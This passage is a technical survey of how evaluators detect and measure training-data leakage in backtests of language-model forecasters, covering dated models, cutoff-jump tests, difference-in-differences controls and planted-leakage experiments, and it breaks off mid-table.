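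As a shortcut, Drinkall and colleagues also took the 2022 model and trained it further on text from an earlier year. They measured how well the resulting models predicted the names of 310 national leaders who took office between 2013 and 2020. Even when the added text came from two years before a leader took office, these models predicted the name much better than models trained only on old text. The same was true of the word "COVID-19" when the added text came from before the pandemic. Further training on old text evidently does not erase what a model has learned.

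Later projects built larger dated models. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduced two series of models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, that use only the text available at each point in time. *NoLBERT* (2025) describes a model trained on text from 1976 to 1995. The training data excludes older text as well as newer because words change meaning. In the early 1900s, for example, "running a program" meant organizing an event.

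Post-training can also bring in later knowledge, so *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) restricts the example questions and answers by date too. One of its models was trained on no data from after 1999 in pretraining or post-training. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024 and based each model's examples on documents from its cutoff year.

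### How later text gets into a dated model

Restricting a training collection by date doesn't reliably exclude later information, because old web pages can contain later additions. Stored versions, such as the old Wikipedia pages that Drinkall and colleagues used, avoid this problem. But developers can still introduce hindsight when they choose which old documents to include, for instance by using a recent model to judge their quality. A recent model that writes practice questions from old documents could also favor topics that became important later.

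Yan and colleagues used perplexity to confirm that each model's knowledge ended in the intended year. This test is useful evidence, but it can miss a few later documents in the training data that reveal outcomes.

### Why a dated model cannot replace the model under test

Dated models are still small. The models in *Time Machine GPT* have 117 million parameters (weights), and those in *DatedGPT* have 1.3 billion. Drinkall and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that efficient training takes about 20 tokens of text per parameter. By that rule, a model with 100 billion parameters would need two trillion tokens of reliably dated text. A developer would also have to train a separate model for each cutoff.

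Small models can be good enough for some tasks. When He and colleagues used ChronoBERT to predict the next day's stock returns from financial news, a trading strategy based on its output earned about as much for its risk as strategies based on leading models trained on later data. They concluded that leakage had only a modest effect on this task. But they used a second statistical model to turn ChronoBERT's output into predictions, and they note that this can make up for weaker language skills, which is help that a model forecasting an election by itself doesn't have.

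An evaluator therefore cannot measure how well Claude Fable 5.2 forecasts by testing a dated model instead, because a low score might reflect the dated model's size. Evaluators can make better use of dated models by comparing them with ordinary models of similar size and ability to estimate how much leakage inflates a score.

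## Tests that detect leakage, and why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

Evaluators who cannot remove later knowledge from a model can still check whether it affected the scores. They usually compare the model's scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on questions that resolved afterwards. If the model does clearly better on the earlier questions, they conclude that it remembered some of the answers.

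### The usual check

The before-and-after comparison is attractive because it needs only scores and dates. Evaluators can run it on a closed model without its weights or training data, and any backtest with questions on both sides of the training cutoff already provides what they need. The comparison also seems sound because a model cannot have learned an outcome that occurred after its training.

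*LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that covers share prices, commodities, weather, electricity and world events. The tested models did 147 percent better, in relative terms, on share-price trends from January 2023 to June 2024, before their cutoffs, than on recent data. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to memorization.

Memory probably explains part of such a large gap. But share prices may also have been easier to predict in the first period. If they rose steadily in 2023 and swung up and down in 2026, for instance, a model with no memory of either year would still do better on 2023.

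Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, point out that a gap in scores between the two periods does not prove leakage, and that similar scores do not rule it out, because the later events may have been more predictable. They still recommend reporting the two scores separately as a minimum.

### False alarms

Zhang and Stadie tested the before-and-after comparison on models that should have passed it. They scored each of five leading models on ForecastBench market questions that resolved at least 30 days after its stated cutoff, so no model could have learned the outcomes. They then split each model's questions at the median resolution date and compared its performance against the crowd forecast between the two halves.

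Four of the five models did better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 Brier points, about six times the lead that FutureSearch considers substantial. An evaluator who saw this pattern in an ordinary backtest would have reported leakage.

Zhang and Stadie attribute the pattern to the models' knowledge being fresher for the earlier half, while the crowd could follow the news throughout.

The argument depends on the stated cutoffs being right, since undisclosed training data from after those dates would also favor the earlier half. Zhang and Stadie report that all five gaps collapsed when they compared the models over one common period. They take this as support for the stated cutoffs, but it could also mean that the questions differed between the models' original periods. The gaps would then still be false alarms, but with a different cause.

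### Leaks that leave no decline

The check can also miss material that a model has certainly or very probably read. For *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025. They had OpenAI's o4-mini turn the theorems into questions that each required more than five steps of reasoning, and kept 1,643 of them. Eight models with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025 answered these questions without web search.

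If having read a paper helped, accuracy should have fallen after each model's cutoff. It rose instead, by an average of 2.2 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues then made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing important terms from the papers' abstracts. Accuracy on these questions mostly fell after the cutoff. They found a similar contrast with multiple-choice questions about events listed on Wikipedia, which they tested in the original wording and again after o4-mini reworded them.

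| Questions | Models tested | Change in accuracy after the cutoff, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Written by o4-mini from the papers | 8 | +2.2 on average |
| Blanks in the abstracts of 400 of these papers | 3 | −0.7 to −2.3 |
| Blanks in the abstracts of papers from an earlier study | 3 | −3.5 to −5.3 |
| Wikipedia events, original wording | 3 | −1.0 to −7.6 |
| Wikipedia events, reworded | 3 | +2.8 to −5.0 |

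They also reworded 400 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a test on which GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear decline after their cutoffs. The same solutions still worked for the new versions, but the decline disappeared.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues used OLMo 2, an open model whose training data are public. They chose 40 papers that were definitely in the data and estimated which of 10,000 sampled training documents had most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked first 77.5 percent of the time for fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5 percent of the time for the questions written by o4-mini, so the model seems to have used the paper much less when answering the o4-mini questions.

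This result suggests that rewriting a question can reduce the effect of leakage as well as hide it, because a model that fails to connect a question with a paper gets little help from having been trained on that paper. Zhang and Stadie interpret the experiments this way. *Test of Time* is therefore strong evidence that a model can have been trained on the source without showing a decline, but weaker evidence that the model's score was inflated.

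Zhang and colleagues warn that the absence of a decline does not prove a test is clean. They suggest that later papers may contain more trivial results, which would make the later questions easier. Higher scores on those questions could offset the decline that a real leak would otherwise produce.

Rewording probably hides less leakage in a forecasting test, because thousands of articles report in many different words who won an election, while a theorem may appear in only one paper. In the Wikipedia test, rewording reduced GPT-4o-mini's decline from 7.6 to 5.0 points but did not remove it.

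### Why more questions do not help

The proof by Zhang and Stadie, mentioned at the start, explains why no amount of data can repair the check. It begins with a simple equation for questions that resolved before the cutoff:

m = m₀ − L

Here m is the model's measured Brier score, m₀ is the score it would have had with legitimate information only, and L is the inflation from leakage. The backtest measures only m. After the cutoff, L is zero, so the measured score equals m₀. But recency can make m₀ different before the cutoff, so the later value cannot be used for the earlier period.

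Suppose two models give exactly the same probability on every question:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score before the cutoff | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Measured score after the cutoff | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Score before the cutoff without leakage | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Inflation | 0 | 0.06 |

Model A did better before the cutoff because it had more recent and more complete knowledge of that period. Model B would have scored 0.20 in both periods if it had not memorized some of the outcomes. An evaluator sees only the first two rows. Thousands more questions would make those figures more precise but would give the evaluator no information about the third row.

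A flat result is just as ambiguous. If a model scores 0.20 both before and after the cutoff, there may be no leakage, or the earlier questions may have been harder and memorized information may have offset the difficulty.

The proof assumes only that leakage helps on average before the cutoff and has no effect afterwards. Under these assumptions, the inflation can be anything from 0 to the average of 1 − m, which is 0.86 in the example. The upper end is absurd, because it describes a model that without leakage would be certain and wrong every time. An evaluator who assumes the model would do at least as well as always answering 0.5 can lower the upper limit to 0.11. But that assumption isn't derived from the scores, and the range is still too wide to be useful.

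Any better test needs information that the scores do not contain. The next section covers methods that use a clean reference to estimate how much leakage inflates scores. The tests below only check for signs of leakage.

### Events that nobody could have predicted

One test is to ask about things nobody could have known on the forecast date. Sarkar and Vafa gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the opening sections of 1,000 company earnings calls from September to November 2019. They asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020, using only information up to the call. The term "COVID-19" did not exist yet, but it appeared in 6.8 percent of the answers. Without the instruction to ignore later information, it appeared in 12.2 percent.

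They also looked for subtler signs of leakage by repeating the exercise with calls from 2018 and asking about risks for 2019. "Pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 2.2 percent of those answers, compared with 8.0 percent of the answers about 2020. The share that mentioned either of these terms or supply chains rose from 19.7 percent for 2019 to 26.6 percent for 2020. A forecaster in 2019 could have had good reasons to mention supply chains, so this evidence is weaker than the appearance of a word that nobody had yet used.

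Sarkar and Vafa built a test with right and wrong answers from US House elections from 2014 to 2022. They gave the model biographies of the two leading candidates in each of 732 races and asked who was more likely to win. The model named the winner 70 to 80 percent of the time even in races decided by two percentage points or less, which researchers often treat as coin tosses.

A positive result is convincing if the events were unpredictable and the prompt did not contain clues to the answer. Anyone repeating the election test should use biographies saved before election day, because an updated page may mention who took office. The 2022 races can serve as a control because the version of Llama 2 used for this test had pretraining data only up to September 2022. Without another leak, it should have predicted the winners of the closest 2022 races correctly about half the time.

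But a positive result does not measure how much leakage inflates scores on ordinary questions. The pandemic was one of the most heavily covered events in history, and a model that can reproduce facts about it may be unable to reproduce the outcome of a small betting market.

A test that finds no leakage is only weak evidence that there is none. Sarkar and Vafa describe their tests as one-sided because they detect only extreme symptoms and can miss leakage elsewhere. Most forecasting tests also contain few events that were close to coin tosses. With 20 such events, a forecaster who guesses at random will get 14 or more right about 6 percent of the time, so even 70 percent accuracy would not be conclusive evidence of leakage.

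### Measuring how firmly a model recalls the outcome

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, first measure what a model remembers and then check whether its forecasts are better where its memory is stronger. They gave Meta's Llama 3.3, which has a December 2023 cutoff, only a company's name, stock symbol and a date. They asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, and allowed "unknown" as an answer.

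They did not rely on the answer itself. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and they used these probabilities to calculate what they call the lookahead propensity:

LAP = P(up) + P(down)

A value near 1 means the model commits to an answer, and a value near 0 means it would output "unknown". The request contains no news, so a confident answer has to come from training. The answer may still be wrong, because LAP measures the model's confidence rather than its accuracy.

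Kodak is an extreme example. On July 28, 2020, the former camera company announced a government loan of $765 million to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318 percent. Given only the name, symbol and date, the model put the probability of a rise at about 0.9999. If a backtest gives this model the Kodak headline and asks whether the news is good, a correct answer is not evidence of skill.

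The second step uses a regression, which estimates how several factors together relate to the next day's share return:

Return = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × LAP + β₃ × (forecast × LAP) + error

The forecast is +1 if the model calls a headline good news, 0 if neutral and −1 if bad. A positive β₃ means the forecasts are more strongly related to actual returns on days the model recalls firmly.

On 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, β₁ was 0.141 and β₃ was 0.162. A "good" rating was therefore associated with a return 0.14 percentage points higher than a neutral rating when the model had no recall, and 0.30 points higher when it had complete recall. Gao and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern when the model used earnings calls to predict companies' investment spending.

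They also checked that the recall was real. The difference between the model's P(up) and P(down) when it was given no news predicted the next day's return only in the half of the sample with the higher LAP values.

A positive β₃ is good evidence that memory improved the forecasts, but it has another possible explanation. Heavily covered days often have large price movements, and on those days even a forecast based only on the headline may be more strongly related to returns. Gao and colleagues controlled for the model's confidence in its forecast, but that does not fully rule out this explanation.

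A null result is harder to interpret, especially near the cutoff. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, a set of slides on the same method, give the average LAP for each year:

| Year | Average LAP for share prices |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.88 |
| 2021 | 0.39 |
| 2022 | 0.18 |
| 2023 | 0.016 |
| 2024 | 0.000 |

LAP was already close to zero in 2023, a year that the training data covered, although they describe the drop as a collapse at the cutoff. The model may have learned little about that year's prices, or it may have learned more than it will state. A low LAP therefore does not prove that a question is safe from leakage.

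The LAP values also weaken one of the supporting results. Gao and colleagues found no significant β₃ on headlines from 2024, as they would expect without leakage. But when LAP is almost zero for every headline, the regression has hardly any variation from which to estimate LAP's effect.

The method could be adapted to yes-or-no forecasting questions by offering "yes", "no" and "unknown" as answers. It requires the probabilities of the first word, which not every developer provides. It would also miss a model that does not recall the outcome but has learned later news that makes one answer more likely.

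### Changing the date in the prompt

A third approach changes a detail that should not matter. In *Fake Date Tests*, a working paper from Russia's central bank, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models a few economic figures and asked for a forecast one year ahead. One version of the prompt used the real date, and the other used February 2030 with the same figures.

For example, both versions might give an interest rate of 3.0 percent, growth of 3.6 percent and inflation of 3.5 percent. One is dated May 15, 2005, and the other February 15, 2030. Both include an instruction to use no knowledge from after May 15, 2002, apart from the figures supplied. A model that follows it has the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should be the same.

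Eliseev and Seleznev repeated this for interest rates, inflation and growth, using 80 dates between 2005 and 2025. They collected 100 forecasts for each version because a model's answers vary between runs. All three models they tested, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, gave significantly different forecasts for the two dates. The differences were largest around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic.

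With the figures from November 2008, all three models gave lower forecasts under the real date. Under that date they mostly treated the figures as the start of a recession, but they gave more weight to the risk of inflation when the date was 2030. DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its recession forecast from the supplied figures alone, so those explanations gave no sign that the date had affected the forecast.

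Failing the test shows that the model used something it associates with the date, unless its answers change with any change of date. Eliseev and Seleznev checked for this by comparing forecasts made under several future dates, when the models could not know about events. The forecasts varied somewhat, and Qwen3's growth forecasts changed with the season, but these differences were usually much smaller than those between the real and false dates.

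However, a model can fail this test without using the outcome. The test's instruction excludes information from the three years before the forecast date as well as everything after it. Kimi-K2 broke the instruction by referring to financial stress and interest-rate cuts from before November 2008, which an ordinary backtest would allow.

The researchers therefore ran a second version in which the information limit was the forecast date itself. All three models failed that too, but this failure can also have a legitimate cause. Given the real date of May 15, 2021, the models could use the fact that the economy was recovering from the pandemic, as any forecaster could at the time, and the false date removed that context.

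The explanations sometimes provide clearer evidence. When Qwen3 forecast inflation as of August 15, 2008, its explanation included the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

Passing this test would be mildly reassuring, but Eliseev and Seleznev caution that it guarantees nothing. The same leaked knowledge could influence both versions equally. The test also suits economic statistics better than most world events, because an evaluator can plausibly move a growth rate to 2030 but not an election between two named candidates.

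### Asking in different words

Rewording test questions is a poor way to detect temporal leakage. Many researchers reword questions and check whether a model's accuracy falls, which suggests that the model had memorized the original wording. But a model whose training data included the result of an election can use that information however the question is phrased.

Zhang and Stadie use paraphrases differently. They ask each question in several ways, combine the answers into one forecast, and look for a pattern in its errors:

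PRC = Cov(P, Y − P)

P is the combined forecast, Y is the outcome (1 or 0), and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. The prediction-residual covariance (PRC) is zero for a well-calibrated forecaster, because high forecasts are no more likely to be too low than too high.

Suppose half of the events happen, and a model without leakage would give each event a probability of 0.5. The table shows how leakage changes the model's forecasts.

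| Leakage | Forecast for events that happen | Forecast for events that do not | PRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Moves each forecast halfway to the outcome | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Complete recall | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With partial leakage, everything the model rates at 75 percent happens and nothing it rates at 25 percent does. Its forecasts lean the right way but are suspiciously underconfident. With complete recall, the model makes no errors, so the test cannot detect the worst kind of leakage.

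Overconfidence can also hide the signal. Language models often give probabilities that are too extreme, which makes the covariance negative. When Zhang and Stadie planted outcomes in a model's training data, the raw PRC stayed negative throughout. It became positive only after they corrected the forecasts for overconfidence and subtracted the value for a matching model without the planted outcomes. On data from leading models, the correction was not stable enough to meet the standard they had set in advance.

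A positive PRC therefore counts as evidence only if the evaluator has first calibrated the forecasts on questions that cannot have leaked. A PRC of zero could mean either no leakage or complete recall.

### Running the model without search

The simplest extra test is to run the model closed-book, with no access to search, and check whether it does better than it plausibly could if it didn't know the outcomes. This also separates knowledge in the weights from leaks in the search results.

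Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the models in FABench appears to know the outcomes, because the best closed-book score on the Brier Index was only 5 points higher than the score for always answering 0.5. A stricter baseline would be to always answer 0.62, since 62 percent of the questions resolved "yes". That would score about 51.5, only 3.5 points below the best model.

An earlier set of questions from March 2026 included 110 market questions that resolved by the end of April. Three models scored between 57.0 and 58.4 on these without search, while a baseline with a constant forecast equal to the share of "yes" outcomes scored 57.0.

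ForecastGym has a better control because it compares a model that could have learned the outcomes with others that could not. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, 2026, after the questions had resolved. Tao and colleagues found that it scored 0.266 closed-book, which is worse than the score from answering 0.5 to every question. Four models released before the questions opened scored between 0.258 and 0.300, so GPT-6.1 Sol had no visible advantage.

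These results rule out memory of a large share of the outcomes, but not memory of a few. FABench's best result corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.203. A model that would score 0.211 without recalling any outcomes could reach that score by recalling 4 percent of them, or about 11 of the 287 questions. In ForecastGym, recalling five of the 144 outcomes would have improved GPT-6.1 Sol's score by about 0.01, much less than the spread among the four older models.

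The prompt can also hide a model's knowledge of later events. ForecastGym tells models not to use such knowledge, and its closed-book version appears to have kept that instruction. A leakage test should instead ask the model to use all of its knowledge.

An unusually good closed-book score is a reason to check for leakage, but it can also come from skill, easy questions or recent knowledge. The evidence for leakage is stronger if the model also does well on events that were close to coin tosses, or if similar models with earlier cutoffs do much worse on the same questions.

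Zhang and Stadie say that a null result can only put an upper bound on leakage. They calculate the smallest effect a test would probably have detected, which is about 2.8 times the standard error. With a standard error of 0.02, a test would usually detect inflation of 0.056 but could easily miss inflation of 0.03.

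## Measuring the inflation against a clean reference

Scores alone are not enough to separate leakage from recency, so measuring the inflation requires outside information about how the model would have scored without leakage. Zhang and Stadie describe two ways to get this information. One relies on knowing when the model's training data ended, and the other on a second model that cannot have learned the outcomes.

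### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

A model's legitimate knowledge goes out of date gradually, so on questions of similar difficulty its error should rise slowly as the resolution dates get later. Memory of outcomes stops suddenly, because a model can have learned a result from the day before its data end but not one from the day after. A sudden rise in error at that date therefore points to leakage:

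Jump = average error just after the cutoff − average error just before it

Suppose a model's Brier score rises slowly from 0.15 to 0.16 over the three months before its cutoff, jumps to 0.20 at the cutoff, and then rises slowly to 0.21 over the next three months. The jump is 0.04. Comparing the averages of the two periods (0.155 and 0.205) would give 0.05, because it also counts the slow rise. Using a shorter period on each side reduces this error but leaves fewer questions.

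Economists call the method regression discontinuity. It assumes that without leakage, the model's error would not have changed abruptly at the cutoff. This continuity assumption would fail if, for example, a forecasting platform added a large batch of easy sports questions in the same week.

Evaluators can test whether a jump in accuracy at the training cutoff comes from leakage by also checking placebo dates, on which the training data did not end. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) illustrates the idea with mayoral elections, where an Islamic candidate takes office if their margin is above zero. At a false cutoff of 1 percent, an Islamic mayor holds office on both sides, so outcomes should not jump. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) recommends running these tests separately on each side of the real cutoff, so that the real effect does not contaminate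 them. For a model with a December cutoff, an evaluator could look for a jump on March 1 using only questions that resolved after December. A jump there would mean that something other than leakage can produce one. Finding no jump is reassuring but does not prove that nothing else changed in December.

The jump can also miss leakage. News from the last weeks before a cutoff may not have reached the training data, so the model may have learned few of those outcomes. Other outcomes are practically settled before the cutoff but only become official afterwards, which makes the questions after the cutoff easier and the jump smaller. Under the wider definition of leakage, some of these later questions are exposed too, because their forecast dates come before the cutoff.

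The jump measures the inflation only for questions close to the cutoff. To correct a whole backtest, an evaluator would have to fit a curve to the model's error after the cutoff and extend it backwards. When Zhang and Stadie tried this on programming problems, the correction for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −0.175 to +0.102, depending on the curve and the period they fitted, so they reported only the jump.

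### Subtracting the change in a clean model

The other method can correct the whole score. It uses a control, a second model that answers the same questions but cannot have learned any of the outcomes. The control's score still changes over time, because later questions may be harder and its knowledge gets older. Subtracting that change from the target model's change leaves the inflation:

Inflation = (target's score after − before) − (control's score after − before)

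| | Target | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score before the target's cutoff | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Brier score after the target's cutoff | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Change | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The inflation is 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04. Adding it to the measured score of 0.14 gives an adjusted score of 0.18, an estimate of how the target would have scored on the earlier questions without leakage. For a measure where higher is better, such as accuracy, the evaluator subtracts the inflation instead. Zhang and Stadie recommend publishing the adjusted score only if the evidence covers the whole backtest, and including a confidence interval. An evaluator who has measured only a jump should report the jump.

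Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The control does not have to forecast as well as the target. A control that scored 0.22 before and 0.24 after would give the same answer. But the method assumes that, without leakage, the two models' scores would change by the same amount.

A weak control breaks this condition. Suppose the evaluator uses a model so old that it has no useful information about either period and scores 0.24 in both. Its change is zero, so the method counts the target's whole change of 0.06 as leakage and gives an adjusted score of 0.20. The extra 0.02 is the ordinary benefit of recency, which the weak control did not have. Zhang and Stadie demonstrated the effect with Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba. They estimated its inflation at 0.020 with GPT-5 as the control and 0.055 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, although neither estimate was statistically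 significant.

The two requirements for a control also conflict. A clean control's training data must end before any of the questions resolve, while the target's data end partway through the test. The control's knowledge is therefore always older, so even a very capable control may gain less from recency than the target does, and the method may then overstate the inflation. The method can also understate it if the control's accuracy declines faster than the target's would have without leakage.

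Evaluators can check how well the control matches the tested model by using questions that resolved after both models' cutoffs, since neither model can have seen those answers in training. If the gap between their scores changes over that period, the assumption that both scores would change equally without leakage is doubtful. Evaluators can also repeat the calculation with several controls, but should choose the main one before seeing any results.

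The models in *DatedGPT* come close to an ideal pair because they share a design and differ mainly in the year their training data ends. The researchers had them classify 61,290 news headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. In the clean test, each year's headlines went to a model whose data ended the previous year. In the other test, the 2024 model rated all the headlines. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratings was associated with a next-day return 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher in the clean test and 33.0 basis points higher in the other.

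Some of the 4.7 basis point difference may not come from leakage. For a headline from November 2016, the clean model's data ended in 2015, while the 2024 model's data also covered the first ten months of 2016, which investors knew about at the time. The 2024 model also did slightly better than the oldest one on general language tests, though the researchers think differences in data quality are unlikely to explain the result.

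### What partial recall is worth

Leakage does not inflate all questions equally. Zhang and Stadie derive how much it inflates each one by assuming that leaked information moves a forecast some share of the way to the outcome. Let p be the forecast the model would have made without leakage, o the outcome (1 or 0), and w the share of the distance it moves. The new forecast is:

p′ = (1 − w)p + wo

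Subtracting o from both sides shows that the remaining distance to the outcome has shrunk by the factor 1 − w:

p′ − o = (1 − w)(p − o)

The Brier score squares this distance, so the new error is (1 − w)² times the old one. The inflation is the difference between the two:

Inflation = (p − o)² − (1 − w)²(p − o)² = w(2 − w) × (p − o)²

In the earlier example, a trace of later news moved a forecast from 0.7 to 0.85, halfway to the outcome of 1. Here w is 0.5, so w(2 − w) is 0.75 and the squared error falls by 75 percent. If the forecast moved only 30 percent of the way, the squared error would still fall by 51 percent.

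The other factor in the formula, (p − o)², is the error the model would have made without leakage. It is large when the outcome is a surprise. In each of the table's three examples, the event happened and the model's forecast moved halfway to the outcome.

| Forecast without leakage | Forecast with leakage | Error without leakage | Error with leakage | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.0025 | 0.0006 | 0.0019 |
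| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The model must also have learned something about the outcome, so an upset that no news site reported causes no inflation. Leakage therefore inflates scores most on surprising outcomes that received wide coverage, and the share of leaked questions is a poor measure of the total inflation. By the figures in the table, a model's total score would improve more from ten half-remembered upsets than from 2,000 half-remembered near-certainties.

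The formula leaves out leaked information that misleads, such as a revised growth figure on the wrong side of a question's threshold. The jump and control methods do not depend on the formula, so they measure the net effect of helpful and misleading leaks.

On tests that score answers only as right or wrong, partial recall does not affect scores disproportionately. If a model would solve a problem unaided with probability p and, when it would fail, reproduces a memorized solution with probability w, the inflation is w(1 − p). For a given w, the inflation is still largest on problems the model would usually fail.

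### Planting leakage in twin models

To test whether these methods work, researchers need models with a known amount of leakage. *Hubble* (2025) provides pairs of language models that differ only in that one model's training data include test questions with their answers, copied a known number of times. Zhang and Stadie reanalyzed the published results for one pair on four standard tests. A single copy raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40 points. According to *Hubble*, the gains mostly did not carry over to similar questions outside the training data.

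Even such closely matched models differ by chance. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026), which uses the same models to test ways of correcting scores, notes that paired models sometimes disagree on questions neither has seen. In the pair Zhang and Stadie used, the model with the added questions was 2.2 points less accurate than its twin on questions with no copies, and they corrected for the difference.

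The Hubble tests have no dates, so they cannot show whether a method separates leakage from recency. To test this, Zhang and Stadie made their own twins from an open Qwen3.5 model. They trained both further on the same 95 million tokens of Wikipedia text, mixed with invented news articles, encyclopedia entries and analysts' notes about ForecastBench questions. One twin's documents stated the outcomes, while the other twin got versions of the same documents with the outcomes left out. Another language model checked that it could answer each question from the first version but not from the second.

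The experiment covered 988 questions that resolved before the twins' artificial cutoff of April 2026. Each question received 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents at random. Zhang and Stadie measured the inflation as the difference between the twins' Brier scores. It was −0.003 on questions without documents, which is within the range of chance. It was about 0.01 with one document, about 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64. A single article can therefore produce an advantage as large as the one FutureSearch considers substantial. The effect would be smaller on an ordinary set of questions, because the researchers excluded 115 that the original model answered correctly and confidently.

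The experiment also showed a real benefit from recent information. On the topics the documents covered, the twin that had not learned the outcomes beat the original model by 0.036.

Zhang and Stadie also used the twins for a partial test of the formula. They estimated w from how far the forecasts had moved, then predicted the inflation for five groups of questions, sorted by how wrong the clean twin had been. With 64 documents, the measured inflation rose from 0.010 on the easiest group to 0.128 on the hardest. Across the tests with 16 and 64 documents, the prediction fell within the margin of error in seven of ten cases. The formula overstated the inflation on the hardest questions, where the model moved a much smaller share of the way to the outcome.

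Sorting questions by the clean twin's actual errors may exaggerate this pattern, since chance errors in its forecasts also affect the sorting. The researchers sorted the questions again by how uncertain the crowd was beforehand. With 64 documents, the inflation was 0.068 in each of the two more predictable thirds and 0.053 in the least predictable third. The formula had predicted an increase to 0.127. So the twins support the claim that leakage helps most where a model would have been badly wrong, but an evaluator cannot easily identify those questions before knowing the outcomes.

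The jump test detected the planted leakage. Comparing the 90 days before and after the artificial cutoff, Zhang and Stadie found a jump of 0.052 for the twin that had learned outcomes and 0.012 for the other. A placebo date 120 days earlier produced no significant jump. But the true inflation, averaged over all 988 questions, was 0.024, less than half of the 0.052 jump.

Much of the excess arose because 83 percent of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the twin that learned them more inclined to answer "no" to every question, including those without documents. This bias did little harm before the cutoff, when about 17 to 18 percent of the answers were "yes", but it raised the twin's Brier score by 0.028 after the cutoff, when 35.5 percent were "yes". The jump counts that later harm as if it were an advantage before the cutoff. Ordinary training data are less repetitive than the planted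 documents, so this effect is probably smaller in commercial models. Even so, a jump shows the total effect of contamination at the cutoff and is not a figure to add to a backtest score.

### A positive control on programming problems

A test that finds planted leakage may still fail on commercial models, whose training data are secret. Zhang and Stadie therefore tried theirs on LiveCodeBench, where other researchers had already documented contamination. The benchmark labels each programming problem with the date of its contest. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) reported that the decline in GPT-4o's scores mentioned earlier began with problems from November 2023, just after the model's stated cutoff, and that a DeepSeek model's performance dropped sharply on problems from after August 2023.

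Zhang and Stadie compared the share of contest problems solved in the 160 days before and after each of six possible cutoffs. Because problems can get harder over time, they subtracted the change in models whose training data ended in 2025. These controls could have learned the solutions to problems on both sides of each cutoff, but they were still suitable for finding a jump because their exposure should not have changed at those dates.

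| Model | Own cutoff | Jump there | Jumps at the five other dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | 0.090 | −0.056 to −0.006 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 0.095 | −0.019 to 0.128 |

Only the jumps at the models' own cutoffs were statistically significant. Claude's 0.128 jump at December 2024, close to the end of the data, had a confidence interval of −0.23 to 0.33. GPT-4o's jump at its own cutoff hardly changed with different control models or with longer or shorter periods. Claude's jump at its own cutoff is weaker evidence, because it fell to 0.079 and was no longer significant when the researchers compared problems of similar difficulty.

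Results for newer models were less clear. GPT-5 Mini and Kimi K2 showed no jump at their cutoffs. GPT-5 showed a significant jump of −0.119, because the control models improved more than it did on problems from after September 2024. Zhang and Stadie treat this as a failure of the assumption that the models would have changed equally. The error is larger than the leakage they found in GPT-4o, so a badly matched control could easily hide a real effect or produce a false one.

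### ForecastBench's archive as the auditor

The best control for a forecasting test is a forecast that someone recorded before the outcome occurred. ForecastBench publishes an archive of such forecasts for researchers (Karger et al.).

Zhang and Stadie used it to audit GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-5.5*, lists the model's knowledge cutoff as December 1, 2025. Zhang and Stadie asked GPT-5.5 questions that had already resolved and compared its answers with archived forecasts from two related models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1. They calculated GPT-5.5's lead on each question as the archived forecast's squared error minus GPT-5.5's. Then they compared its average lead on questions that resolved in the 90 days before the cutoff with its average lead on those that resolved in the 90 days after.

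GPT-5.5's lead was 0.078 Brier points larger before the cutoff, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.057 to 0.124. The estimate rests on three assumptions:

- The archived forecasts contain no leakage.
- Without leakage, GPT-5.5's lead would have shown no jump or trend across the cutoff.
- OpenAI's cutoff date is right to within about a month.

The archive's deadlines support the first of these. To check the second, the researchers measured how GPT-5.5's lead changed after the cutoff, when no outcome could have leaked. It shrank by 0.0015 points a month, and correcting for this trend lowered the jump to 0.074. The confidence interval would reach zero only if the lead had shrunk about 17 times as fast. This check cannot detect a different trend before the cutoff, because leakage would be mixed in with it.

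To check the date, they moved the assumed cutoff and calculated the result they should see if the only real jump was on December 1. They expected 0.036 and measured 0.037 with the cutoff 30 days too late, and expected 0.007 and measured 0.005 with it 60 days too late. The values matched less well when they moved the cutoff earlier. At 60 days too early, they expected 0.042 but measured −0.017, with only 18 questions before the assumed cutoff.

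| Version of the test | Jump | 95% confidence interval | Questions before and after |
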